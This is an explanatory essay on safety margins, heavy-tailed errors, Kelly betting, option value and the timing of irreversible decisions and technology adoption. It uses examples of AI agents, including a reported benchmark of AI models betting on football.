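The best margin changes little with the cost of a crossing. If an overweight lorry cost 50,000 euros, the best margin would be 7.1 tonnes, only 1.5 tonnes more. The spread affects the margin much more. Halving the standard deviation to 1 tonne reduces the best margin to 3 tonnes and the cost of a trip to about 67 euros. An operator who is unsure of the cost of a crossing can therefore still choose a reasonable margin, but one who misjudges the spread may not. If the standard deviation is really 4 tonnes, a margin of 5.6 tonnes lets 8% of lorries cross overweight, and a trip costs over 500 euros.

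### Margins in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy clinics do this kind of calculation. A tumour is never in exactly the planned place, because organs move and staff position the patient slightly differently each day. If part of it falls outside the beam, cancer cells may survive, so doctors also irradiate a rim of healthy tissue around the tumour.

Many clinics use a formula that the physicist Marcel van Herk and colleagues derived:

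margin = 2.5 × Σ + 0.7 × σ.

Here σ measures the errors that change from session to session, and Σ measures how much the error that recurs at every session varies between patients. According to *Markerless dynamic tumor tracking (MDTT) radiotherapy using diaphragm as a surrogate*, a recurring error can come from outlining the target wrongly during planning. A recurring error shifts the whole dose away from the tumour, while the varying errors only blur the dose around it.

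Both kinds of error can average zero across patients. The recurring kind gets more than three times the weight because a patient whose tumour is 5 mm out of place at every session never receives an offsetting error in the other direction. The factor of 2.5 comes from the bell curve in three dimensions, where 90% of errors lie within 2.5 standard deviations of the centre. The formula is designed to give 90% of patients at least 95% of the prescribed dose, so about one in ten will receive less.

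A smaller spread allows a smaller margin. In *Correlation between the setting of gating window width and setup accuracy*, breast cancer patients held a deep breath during treatment, and the beam was on only while they stayed within a set window. Narrowing the window from 4 mm to 3 mm reduced Σ from 2.42 to 1.69 mm and σ from 3.02 to 1.33 mm in one direction, which cut the required margin from 8.16 to 5.15 mm. In another direction, the narrower window made almost no difference.

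*Reducing the margin in prostate radiotherapy* compares a clinic's usual margin of 7 mm in every direction with margins of 3 to 6 mm. It estimates how much less radiation the neighbouring organs would receive if the clinic tracked the prostate's position during treatment. For a spherical target 5 cm across, a 7 mm margin adds about 72 cubic centimetres of healthy tissue, more than the volume of the target, while a 3 mm margin adds about 26.

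### When extreme errors are more common

These calculations assume errors follow a bell curve, but real errors often include more extreme values. The table compares a bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution that has the same standard deviation (a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom).

| Margin in standard deviations | Chance of crossing, bell curve | Chance of crossing, heavy tails | At least one crossing in 30 rounds, bell curve | At least one crossing in 30 rounds, heavy tails |
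|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 9.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 50% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.69% | 4% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.31% | 0.1% | 9% |

With a margin of two standard deviations, a crossing is almost equally likely under the bell curve and the heavy-tailed distribution, so an operator who counts errors of that size will see nothing wrong. With a margin of four, a crossing is about a hundred times as likely with heavy tails. Doubling the margin therefore makes crossings about 700 times rarer under the bell curve but less than seven times rarer with heavy tails.

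In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) illustrate the difference between thin and heavy tails with body weight and wealth. No one weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion. Where tails are heavy, most of the harm comes from the largest single event. They also argue that people who distrust a model should be more careful, because doubt about the model widens the range of possible outcomes and raises the chance of disaster.

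A clean record gives limited reassurance. If 300 lorries have crossed and none was overweight, the true rate of overweight lorries could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trips without an overweight lorry. An independent barrier often protects better than a wider margin. A weighbridge that stops every lorry above 40 tonnes works however the errors are distributed, as long as its scales are accurate.

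### Repeated exposure

If the chance of crossing in one round is p and the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one crossing in n rounds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a margin of two standard deviations, the chance of crossing the danger level at least once reaches about 50% after 30 rounds. This total chance is what matters when a single crossing ends the sequence, as when an overweight lorry destroys a bridge. If the lorry only incurs a fine, the operator can pay it and carry on. Keeping the total chance to 1% requires a margin of 3.4 standard deviations over 30 trips and 4.3 over 1,000, if the errors follow a bell curve. When many copies of one model make the same mistake together, the rounds are not independent and crossings come in clusters.

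Taleb and colleagues give the example of a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin. For anyone who keeps taking that risk, the probability of ruin approaches 1. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

This is true if the risk stays constant and the rounds never end. Over 100 rounds, a risk of one in 10,000 adds up to only about 1%, and it takes about 6,900 rounds for ruin to become more likely than not. The risk may also fall as people learn. If it starts at 1% and halves every round, the total never reaches 2%, however many rounds there are. An operator therefore needs to estimate how many rounds there will be and whether the risk is falling.

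### Losses that compound

Spread can also do damage gradually, without a danger level. A fund that gains 10% one year and loses 10% the next, in either order, ends with 99% of its original money. With a gain and a loss of 50%, it ends with 75%. The changes average zero in both cases, but they multiply instead of adding. The household billed 6 euros too much in March and 6 too little in April got its money back because those errors added.

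Investors call this loss volatility drag. For moderate changes,

growth per round ≈ average change − ½σ².

With changes of +10% and −10%, the variance σ² is 0.01, so the drag is 0.5% a round, or 1% over two rounds. This drag is the Jensen gap of the logarithm, which is concave.

### The Kelly rule

A larger stake in a favourable bet raises both the average gain and the drag. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), Bell Labs researcher John Kelly worked out the stake that makes money grow fastest for a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable private wire. Suppose the tips are right 60% of the time and the bets pay even money, so that a win doubles the stake and a loss forfeits it.

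Staking everything on each bet gives the highest expected wealth, which grows by 20% a round and reaches 6.2 times the starting amount after ten rounds. But the gambler goes broke unless they win all ten bets, and the chance of that is 0.6%.

Suppose the gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction f of whatever money is left. A win multiplies the money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many rounds about 60% of the bets win, so the average growth in the logarithm of the gambler's money is

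g(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

per round. This is greatest where its slope, 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), is zero, which gives f = 0.6 − 0.4 = 20%. When a winning bet pays b times the stake, the best fraction is (bp − q)/b, where p is the chance of winning and q the chance of losing.

The table compares different stakes. Typical wealth is what the gambler has if exactly 60 of 100 bets win. The last column gives the approximate chance that the gambler's money ever falls to half the starting amount.

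| Stake | Growth per round | Expected wealth after 100 rounds | Typical wealth after 100 rounds | Chance of falling to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.50% | 7 times | 4.5 times | 10% |
| 20% | 2.01% | 50 times | 7.5 times | 45% |
| 30% | 1.47% | 339 times | 4.4 times | 75% |
| 40% | −0.24% | 2,200 times | 0.8 times | 100% |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake because a few very lucky gamblers win enormous sums. Typical wealth is highest at a 20% stake, and it shrinks over many rounds if the stake is above about 39%.

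Near the best stake, betting too much and betting too little reduce growth by similar amounts. Staking 10% instead of 20% lowers growth by 0.51 percentage points a round, and staking 30% lowers it by 0.54. Further from the best stake, betting too much does far more harm. A gambler who bets too little can lose at most the whole 2.01 points of growth, by not betting at all. A gambler who stakes 50% loses 3.4% a round, which is 5.4 points worse than the best stake.

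Betting too much also deepens the losses along the way. Stakes of 10% and 30% produce nearly the same growth, but a gambler staking 30% is over seven times as likely to lose half the starting money at some point.

The mathematician Edward Thorp, who used the rule at blackjack, gives an example with a smaller advantage in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006), an even-money bet that wins 53% of the time. The best stake is 6% of wealth, and wealth shrinks in the long run at stakes above about 12%. Someone who always stakes a fraction of their wealth never quite reaches zero if money is infinitely divisible, so Thorp counts it as ruin when wealth eventually falls below every positive amount.

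The safety margin between 6% and 12% depends on the model of returns. *Betting Around the Clock* (2026) repeats the example with models in which the pace of events also varies at random. With one choice of parameters, the boundary of ruin is at 6%, so a gambler who followed Kelly's rule would have no margin.

People find the rule hard to discover. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each to bet on a simulated coin that they knew came up heads 60% of the time. They had half an hour, enough for about 300 flips. The researchers capped the prize at $250 but told only players who came close to the cap. In simulations, betting a steady 10% to 20% of the player's current money reached the cap about 95% of the time, and betting 5% or 40% reached it about 70% of the time.

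Only 21% of the players reached the cap, and 28% went bust. The players' average stake was 15% of their money, which would have been a good choice if they had kept to it. But they bet too little and then too much, and 18 of them staked everything on one flip. Many also raised their stakes after losses.

### Unbiased errors in the estimated odds

In most real bets nobody knows the exact chance of winning. Suppose an AI estimates it for the 60% bet and uses Kelly's rule to choose the stake. Half the time its estimate is 55% and half the time 65%, so its errors average zero. It stakes 10% or 30% of its money, which grows by an average of 1.49% a round instead of the 2.01% it would get with exact estimates. If the estimates are 50% and 70%, the errors still average zero, but the AI stakes nothing or 40%, and its money shrinks by an average of 0.12% a round.

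Many professional gamblers and investors protect themselves by staking half of what the rule recommends. When the estimates are 50% and 70%, half stakes give growth of 1.01% a round, while full stakes lose money. When the estimates are 55% and 65%, half stakes give growth of 1.38% a round, slightly less than full stakes. Half stakes raise growth only when the errors are large, but they reduce the depth of losses in both cases.

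Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports a simulation of how much safer half stakes are than full stakes. A gambler with $1,000 made 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14%, and the simulation ran 1,000 times. With full stakes, the median result was $17,269, but 130 runs finished no better than they started and the worst ended with $18. With half stakes, the median was $8,043, 46 runs failed to finish ahead, and the worst ended with $145. The gambler knew the true odds in every run, so the losses came from bad luck alone.

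### AI models with a betting budget

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that had to both estimate the odds and choose the stakes. Five models each bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season in five runs. They had decades of match data and could write and run their own forecasting programs. Each run began with the equivalent of £100,000, and the goal was to grow it as fast as possible over the long term.

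All five models lost money on average. GPT-5.4 lost 8% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11%, while Kimi K2.5 lost 90%. Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 lost everything.

Nearly all the models discussed Kelly's rule, but in seven runs the model wrote code for it and never used it, and in nine others it had no principled way of choosing stakes. In one run, Kimi K2.5 had a correct Kelly function but kept making errors when it tried to place bets, and accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

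Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to weak forecasts. A bettor's money grows only if their probabilities are closer to the truth than those implied by the bookmaker's odds, and the bookmakers also kept about 5%. Without an advantage, the Kelly stake is zero. The rules required a bet on every matchday but allowed penny bets, and in one run GPT-5.4 switched to these after concluding it could not beat the market.

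Kelly's rule makes a bad forecast more expensive because it sets the largest stakes where the forecast differs most from the odds. Luton Town had not played in the league during the years the data covered, so the models' forecasts for its matches were unreliable and often suggested a big advantage for the bettor. One run of GLM-5 stopped betting on Luton for this reason but kept betting freely on the other two newly promoted teams.

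Runs that kept updating their forecasting models lost 11% on average, while runs that never did lost 70%. Stronger AI models were also more likely to update, so updating may not explain the whole difference. The experiment covers only one season, and different luck could have changed the ranking. It is still clear evidence that an AI model can describe a sound rule for avoiding ruin and then fail to follow it.

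### Growth over time or expected utility

Nobody disputes Kelly's arithmetic. Economists and some physicists disagree about whether it tells people how much to stake.

Kelly wrote that he used the logarithm because logarithms of wealth add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and not because of how the gambler values money. In an endless game, his gambler will almost surely get ahead of anyone staking a different fixed fraction and stay ahead. Kelly acknowledged that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best strategy depends on how the gambler compares being broke with being rich, and that if the gambler cannot reinvest winnings, the best strategy is to maximise the expected value of each bet.

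The physicist Ole Peters applies the argument from growth more widely. An expected value averages over everything that might happen, but a person lives through only one sequence of events. In the table, gamblers who stake 40% gain an average of 8% a round as a group, yet almost every one eventually loses money. A process is ergodic if its average across possible outcomes equals its average over time, and compounding wealth is not ergodic. Peters (2011), in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, argues that the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli unknowingly replaced the average across possible worlds with growth over time when he proposed measuring the value of money by its logarithm. In a 2019 article in *Nature Physics*, Peters accused mainstream economics of assuming ergodicity indiscriminately.

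Mainstream economists use expected utility theory, which assigns a value, or utility, to each possible outcome and recommends the choice with the highest average utility. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that Kelly's rule is best only for people whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. He also pointed out that no sequence of favourable bets is long enough to guarantee a good result. Ziemba, who defends the rule, agrees with both points and illustrates the second with the run that ended with $18.

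Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches for an investor who divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. If the risky asset earns m more on average and its returns have variance σ², the growth rule puts a share m/σ² of the money into it. Expected utility, in its most common form, gives a share of m/(γσ²), where γ measures the investor's dislike of risk. The two agree when γ is 1, the case of logarithmic utility. An investor with γ = 2 should hold half as much, which is the half stake that cautious gamblers use.

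Peters and Adamou (2018) instead explain the overlap in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* by arguing that maximising growth produces logarithmic utility when gains compound and ordinary expected value when they add. A person's circumstances can then explain what economists treat as taste. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) found some support for this in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, where the same people behaved roughly as if their utility were logarithmic in a compounding game and linear in an additive one.

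Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, question that evidence, which was still preliminary when they examined it. Players were paid only at the end, based on 10 of their 312 choices, and the compounding game was harder to work out, which could have made them more cautious. Doctor and colleagues also reply that expected utility requires no assumption about averages over time, because it applies even to one person making one choice.

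Their example against the growth rule has three rounds. Process A cuts a person's wealth to a thousandth in every round. In each round, process B has a 99.99% chance of multiplying the person's wealth by ten and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power 200,000. A has the higher average growth rate, but almost everyone would choose B, because someone who starts with $10,000 ends with less than a cent under A and has a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million under B.

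The example depends on having only three rounds. Over 20,000 rounds, the chance of the disaster in B is about 86%, and the growth rate is a much better guide. The example therefore counts against maximizing growth as a universal rule, but Kelly had already excluded games that end early.

In practice, the two sides often give similar advice. Haghani and Dewey note that most people dislike risk more than logarithmic utility implies, so they maximize expected utility by staking less than the Kelly stake. Only someone unusually tolerant of risk should stake more. The choice of theory matters most when a game is short or when losing everything would be worse for a person than the size of the loss suggests.

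### Precaution when ruin is possible

Taleb and colleagues propose a stricter rule for actions that could ruin a whole society or the natural world, rather than a single gambler. If an action is suspected of risking severe global harm, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe, and its supporters have to provide the evidence.

They reason that permanent destruction does infinite harm, because the harm continues for all future time. Any nonzero chance of it therefore outweighs every finite benefit, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works. Evidence from experience comes too late, because the first disaster is already permanent.

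They limit the rule to harm that can spread through a whole system and cannot be reversed. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because an accident would do local damage and engineers have studied the risks. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops because the plants can spread and breed with wild ones. The rule clearly doesn't cover an overweight lorry or a bankrupt betting account, so the operator can weigh the advantages and disadvantages of a safety margin in the usual way.

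The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had earlier rejected strong versions of the precautionary principle as "literally paralyzing" in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argues that every option, including doing nothing, carries risks to health or the environment, so a principle that forbids all risky choices forbids every option and gives no direction.

Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein does not distinguish local harm from global ruin. Crossing the road is risky, but a pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else. They argue that their rule covers few actions, so it leaves people free to experiment wherever failures stay small.

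This answers the objection only if just one of the options could lead to ruin. If a new technology has some chance of causing a global catastrophe and some chance of preventing one, adopting it and rejecting it both have an infinite expected loss, and the only way to choose is to compare the probabilities. Taleb and colleagues advise removing sources of danger in preference to adding new interventions, whose side effects nobody can foresee. That helps when human activity causes the threat, but not when the threat is an asteroid, because there is no activity to stop.

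The same comparison arises in the dispute over modified crops. Supporters say that banning them risks hunger. Taleb and colleagues answer that hunger comes from bad economic and agricultural policy, and that the United States uses over 40% of its corn for fuel. If they are right, a ban would do little harm and precaution is easy to justify. But their answer is still a claim about the risks of inaction, and Sunstein says every decision has to include those risks.

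## Deciding whether to take an action that cannot be undone

When an action is irreversible, overestimating its value can do more harm than underestimating it by the same amount. An AI that underestimates a good action and postpones it can still take it a day later, but if it overestimates a bad action and takes it, the harm is permanent. So it can be right to wait even when an action looks worthwhile on average.

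### A two-day example

Suppose an AI manages a company's property, and someone offers to buy one of the warehouses. Tomorrow a customer will say whether it is placing a large order. If the customer doesn't order, the company has no use for the warehouse, and selling it is worth €12,000. If the customer does order, the company will have to rent space elsewhere, and the sale leaves it €8,000 worse off. The two outcomes are equally likely, so selling today is worth €2,000 on average. That estimate is unbiased, because it is €10,000 too low half the time and €10,000 too high the other half.

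The buyer will hold the offer open for a day for a fee of 1. If the AI waits, it sells only if there is no order, so waiting is worth ½ × 12 + ½ × 0 − 1 = 5.

If the contract lets the company cancel the sale tomorrow for 1, selling today is worth ½ × 12 − ½ × 1 = 5.5. This is slightly more than waiting, because the company pays to cancel only if the news is bad. Selling today is better than waiting as long as cancelling costs less than 2.

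Without that right, waiting when there is no order costs 1, while selling when there is an order costs 7 more than waiting would have. By the cut-off formula, the AI should sell today only if the chance of no order is above 7/(7 + 1), or 87.5%. If it could learn nothing by waiting, the cut-off would be 8/(8 + 12), or 40%. If the chance of no order is below about 8%, the sale is so unlikely to be worthwhile that the AI should drop it and save the fee. Pauker and Kassirer's doctor, who can treat, test or do nothing, faces the same kind of choice.

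Irreversibility also makes it dangerous to keep reconsidering. Suppose an AI reviews a company's old files every night and deletes a file if it estimates that deleting is worth more than keeping. For one file, deleting is really worth 2 less than keeping. The nightly estimates of this difference are unbiased and independent, with a standard deviation of 5. The AI has about a 34% chance of wrongly deleting the file on the first night, and an over 98% chance of doing so within ten nights. A file that is really worth 2 more deleted than kept might survive a night or two by mistake, but it would soon be deleted too. If the AI instead averaged its ten estimates and decided once, it would have about a 10% chance of deleting the first file.

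### Option value

Economists worked out the theory of such choices for land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered the development of a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) set out a simple version with two periods, in which development is permanent, but a planner who preserves the land in the first period can choose again in the second, knowing by then what both uses are worth.

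Let D be the second-period benefit of developed land and P the benefit of preserved land. A planner who ignores the prospect of learning values the second choice at the larger of the two averages. A planner who expects to know D and P before choosing will get the larger of the two actual values each time. The difference is the option value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value:

option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

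The option value is a Jensen gap. It is never negative, because the larger of two numbers is a convex function of them. For the warehouse, selling gives 12 or −8 with equal probability, and keeping it gives 0. The larger values are 12 and 0, which average 6. The averages are 2 for selling and 0 for keeping, and the larger is 2. The option value is the difference between 6 and 2, which is 4. It arises even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

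Spread does no harm here, because the decision-maker can refuse the bad outcomes. The table shows sales that are all worth 2 on average.

| Worth of the sale, with equal chances | Sell today | Option value | Wait a day for a fee of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 or +1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| +6 or −2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| +12 or −8 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| +22 or −18 | 2 | 9 | 10 |

In the first row, the news has no option value because the company would sell either way.

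Michael Hanemann clarified that option value is the value of information to someone who has not yet acted. Once the company has sold the warehouse, the customer's answer is no use to it. The economist Myrick Freeman had disputed that option value is always positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, reply that he had mistaken it for the overall advantage of preserving, which can be negative. If the buyer charged 5 to hold the offer open, the option value would still be 4, but the company should sell today. Arrow and Fisher had already said that an irreversible action can be worth taking.

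Fisher and Hanemann also estimate the option value of a mountain tract in Mexico that is home to a wild relative of corn. Unlike farmed corn, the plant grows back every year, and breeders might use it to develop a cheaper crop. With partly hypothetical figures, the expected future benefit is 3.111 billion dollars from developing the tract and 0.763 billion from preserving it. But a preserved tract can still be developed later, so waiting doesn't rule out the larger benefit. Developing at once is therefore right only if its first-period benefit exceeds that of preservation by at least the option value, which is 0.328 billion dollars.

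Estimates of option value from real decisions are scarce. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than putting a proper price on the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In another study, researchers asked 158 people what they would pay to clean up a lake in Iowa. The answers implied that people would need compensation of over 75% of the average amount they would pay to give up the chance to learn more before deciding.

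### How large a margin to require

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. Investing now gives up the option to invest later, so a firm should count the lost option as part of the cost. The expected gain must then exceed the direct cost by a margin that grows with uncertainty.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out their basic model, in which a firm can build a factory now or a year from now. Suppose the factory would earn 100 this year, and from next year either 140 or 60 a year forever, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth an average of 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 today, so if it costs 900, building now gains 200 on average. If the firm waits and learns that the factory will earn 140 a year, it builds and gains 640. If it learns that the factory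 will earn 60 a year, it doesn't build, because the factory would be worth only 660. The average gain from waiting is half of 640, which is 291 when discounted by a year, so waiting is better than building now.

The next table shows how low the cost must be for building now to be the better choice. The factory is worth 1,100 on average in every row.

| Yearly earnings from next year, with equal chances | Highest cost at which building now is best | Average worth divided by that cost |
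|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 1,100 | 1.0 |
| 120 or 80 | 917 | 1.2 |
| 140 or 60 | 733 | 1.5 |
| 180 or 20 | 367 | 3.0 |

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) simulates investments whose benefits and costs change continuously, and finds that under quite ordinary assumptions it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) found that only possible bad news matters for the decision to wait. He says that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain. Suppose the good outcome in the factory example is 250 a year instead of 140. The factory is then worth far more, but 733 is still the highest cost at which the firm should build now. The firm would build in the good case whether or not it waited, so the size of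 the good outcome doesn't affect whether it should wait. Similarly, waiting in the warehouse example gains ½ × 8 − 1 = 3 whether a good sale is worth 12 or 30.

This holds as long as waiting does not forfeit part of the good outcome. *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* likewise finds that the point at which a firm should invest can stay the same when only sufficiently high profits change. So when someone is deciding whether an AI should act today, the AI needs to be accurate about how likely and how severe the bad outcomes are. If it underestimates them, it will act too soon, whereas it may still get the timing right if it is too optimistic about the good outcome.

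Arrow and Fisher's option value can differ from Dixit and Pindyck's. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that the first is the value of learning to someone who preserves, and the second is the net value of preserving when learning is possible. For the warehouse, learning raises the value of waiting from 1 to 5, so Arrow and Fisher's option value is 4. Waiting with learning is worth 3 more than selling today, so Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 3.

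Fisher had argued that the two are equivalent. In this example they differ by the buyer's fee, so they would be equal if waiting were free. An operator can use either number, but subtracting the fee from 3 would count it twice.

### When waiting is the wrong choice

Waiting is worthwhile only if useful information arrives. Suppose the company relies on a forecast of the customer's answer that is right 80% of the time. Waiting for the forecast is worth 3, still more than selling today. If the forecast is right only 70% of the time, waiting is worth 2, no more than selling today. The OECD makes the general point that delay gains nothing if more information cannot resolve the ignorance.

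Sometimes the only way to get information is to act. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where companies find out how much there is by drilling. They concede to Freeman and two other critics that this strengthens the case for some development. But they think such situations are unusual in environmental decisions, because scientists can usually study a forest's plants without clearing the forest.

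Even when learning requires action, a small action may be enough. Suppose the company could sell a tenth of the warehouse today and that this alone would reveal whether it needs the space. If it doesn't need the space, it sells the rest tomorrow. If it does, it keeps the rest and has lost 0.8. After paying a fee of 0.9 to hold the offer on the other nine tenths, the company gains 4.7 on average, compared with 2 for selling everything at once. How large the trial should be depends on how much more a larger one would reveal.

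The fee for waiting must also be low, since selling today is better if it exceeds 4. The opportunity must be likely to last through the delay. If the buyer might walk away overnight and keep the fee, waiting is better only if the offer is more than 50% likely to still be there in the morning.

The argument can reverse when delay itself does permanent damage. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr study a pollutant that builds up and decays slowly, as greenhouse gases do. Society can cut emissions once, at a cost it cannot recover. That favours waiting, but the buildup of the pollutant is also nearly irreversible, which favours acting.

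In their model, the amount of pollutant varies at random. Small variation can make the best time to cut emissions earlier or later, depending on the costs and on how fast the pollutant decays. When the variation is large enough, society should cut emissions immediately, because the harm curve is convex and more variation raises the expected damage without changing the cost of the cuts.

Pindyck had reached the opposite conclusion about a different kind of uncertainty. When people are unsure how much the damage will matter to them, more uncertainty is a reason to delay. So knowing that a decision is uncertain and irreversible is not enough to tell whether to delay it. Saphores and Carr's model is simple, with a single cut in emissions and no technical progress.

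Fisher and Hanemann prove the basic result for a choice between full development and none. But when the planner can choose amounts in between, the prospect of learning does not always favour a smaller commitment today. Saphores and Carr cite Larry Epstein's 1980 paper as an early demonstration that the effect can fail when some of Arrow and Fisher's assumptions are relaxed.

### Does maximising expected value favour irreversible actions?

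Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that some tasks done entirely on computers will resist automation, partly because their consequences are irreversible, such as publishing a judge's sentence or starting a patient on chemotherapy. According to Li, most AI systems are designed to maximise expected value in a one-shot calculation that ignores what the decision-maker could learn later, which creates "a structural bias toward irreversible action". Li cites Arrow and Fisher, and Dixit and Pindyck, in support.

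The claim is true of one-shot calculations. An AI that compares only selling the warehouse today, worth 2, with keeping it, worth 0, will sell. An AI that also considers waiting, worth 5, will wait. Both maximise expected value, but the second removes the bias by including tomorrow's decision in the calculation.

The economists Li cites were correcting the same omission in cost-benefit analysis, where analysts commonly replace uncertain quantities with their averages, which hides the value of deciding later. The OECD notes that the rule for choosing is still to compare expected values when waiting is an option. Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that option value is not a separate benefit if the analyst has properly accounted for future information.

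Many AI systems make this kind of calculation. A classifier that approves or rejects each case once cannot wait. A model that predicts only the average worth of an action discards the spread that option value depends on. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on its total reward over a sequence of actions, can teach it to wait, but only if the training includes cases where waiting brings information and where mistakes have lasting consequences.

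An AI that considers waiting can still act too soon if it is overconfident. Suppose it puts the chance of no order at 95% when the true chance is 60%. Its estimate is above the 87.5% cut-off, so it sells at once. At the true chance, selling is worth 4 on average and waiting is worth 6.2. Calibrating its probabilities would fix this.

Li also draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who proposed giving disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes when consequences are irreversible. Option value doesn't support this separate claim, since the warehouse example gives every euro the same weight. The case for extra weight is stronger where a loss could mean ruin.

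### How fast to adopt a technology that may do lasting damage

Governments face a version of the warehouse problem when a new technology may turn out to be harmful and hard to withdraw. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a faster-improving one, such as generative AI. The new technology may prove to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they suffer damage proportional to the technology's capability.

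The longer no disaster happens, the less likely one becomes. In the model's main example, the chance that a disaster will ever come starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should switch when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first, and adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up.

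The example assumes that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the best plan is to take about 40 years to adopt it in every sector. If it grows 1.8 points faster, the best plan takes almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because faster progress makes a disaster worse. It also makes the distant future count for more, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefit. The planner in the model is indifferent to risk and waits only because the damage may be irreversible.

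These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The two technologies start out equally good, so switching early gains little. With the slower growth rate, the model's formula implies that no sector should switch for about 18 years, and by then the new technology is only 11% better than the old one. A technology that was much better from the start would spread sooner. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster progress speeds up adoption instead. Acemoglu and Lensman say that readers should interpret the conclusions with caution.

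Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to a different assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, that society learns about harms as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning from real use.

The best time and scale for adopting a technology can depend on whether adoption can be undone and on how harm comes to light. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each. The chance that it is harmful is 25%, so its average value is zero if nobody learns whether it is harmful. The second period counts for 0.9 times as much as the first. In Gans's model, the chance that harm comes to light in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. If adoption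 is reversible, the best policy is to adopt everywhere at once and withdraw if harm appears. If it is irreversible, the best policy is to adopt in half the economy and expand if no harm appears. If harm came to light over time regardless of adoption, it would be best to delay irreversible adoption until the second period.

So the dispute is about whether testing can reveal the harms of AI before wide use, and the answer may vary by harm. Laboratory tests can show whether a model gives dangerous instructions, but it is much harder to use them to find out how a chatbot affects the job market or children's learning over several years. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that adopting the technology in a few sectors first could be a useful experiment, but they leave this to later work.

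*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two ways of learning. In its model, a firm can expand a technology but never scale it back, and both expansion and the passage of time reveal how dangerous the technology is. The firm gains more than society does if the technology is good, or bears less of the harm if it is bad. The regulator may know less than the firm and doesn't know exactly how the firm learns or what it wants.

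Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the expansion it would choose if it were in control, and adjusts it as information arrives. The firm may expand more slowly but not faster. Because the firm is more eager to expand than society is, any reason that makes it hold back is good enough for society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy does better for society in the worst case, and that among the policies that do equally well in that case, the cap is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Someone must still measure the technology's scale and enforce the limit, and they leave open who should do so.

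Taxes are an alternative, but they require the regulator to know more. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a tax on using the technology can bring adoption to the best rate if the regulator can set it sector by sector. A single tax for all sectors can do so only if the sectors that would harm society most are also those whose firms would lose most. If they aren't, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen can do better than leaving firms alone.

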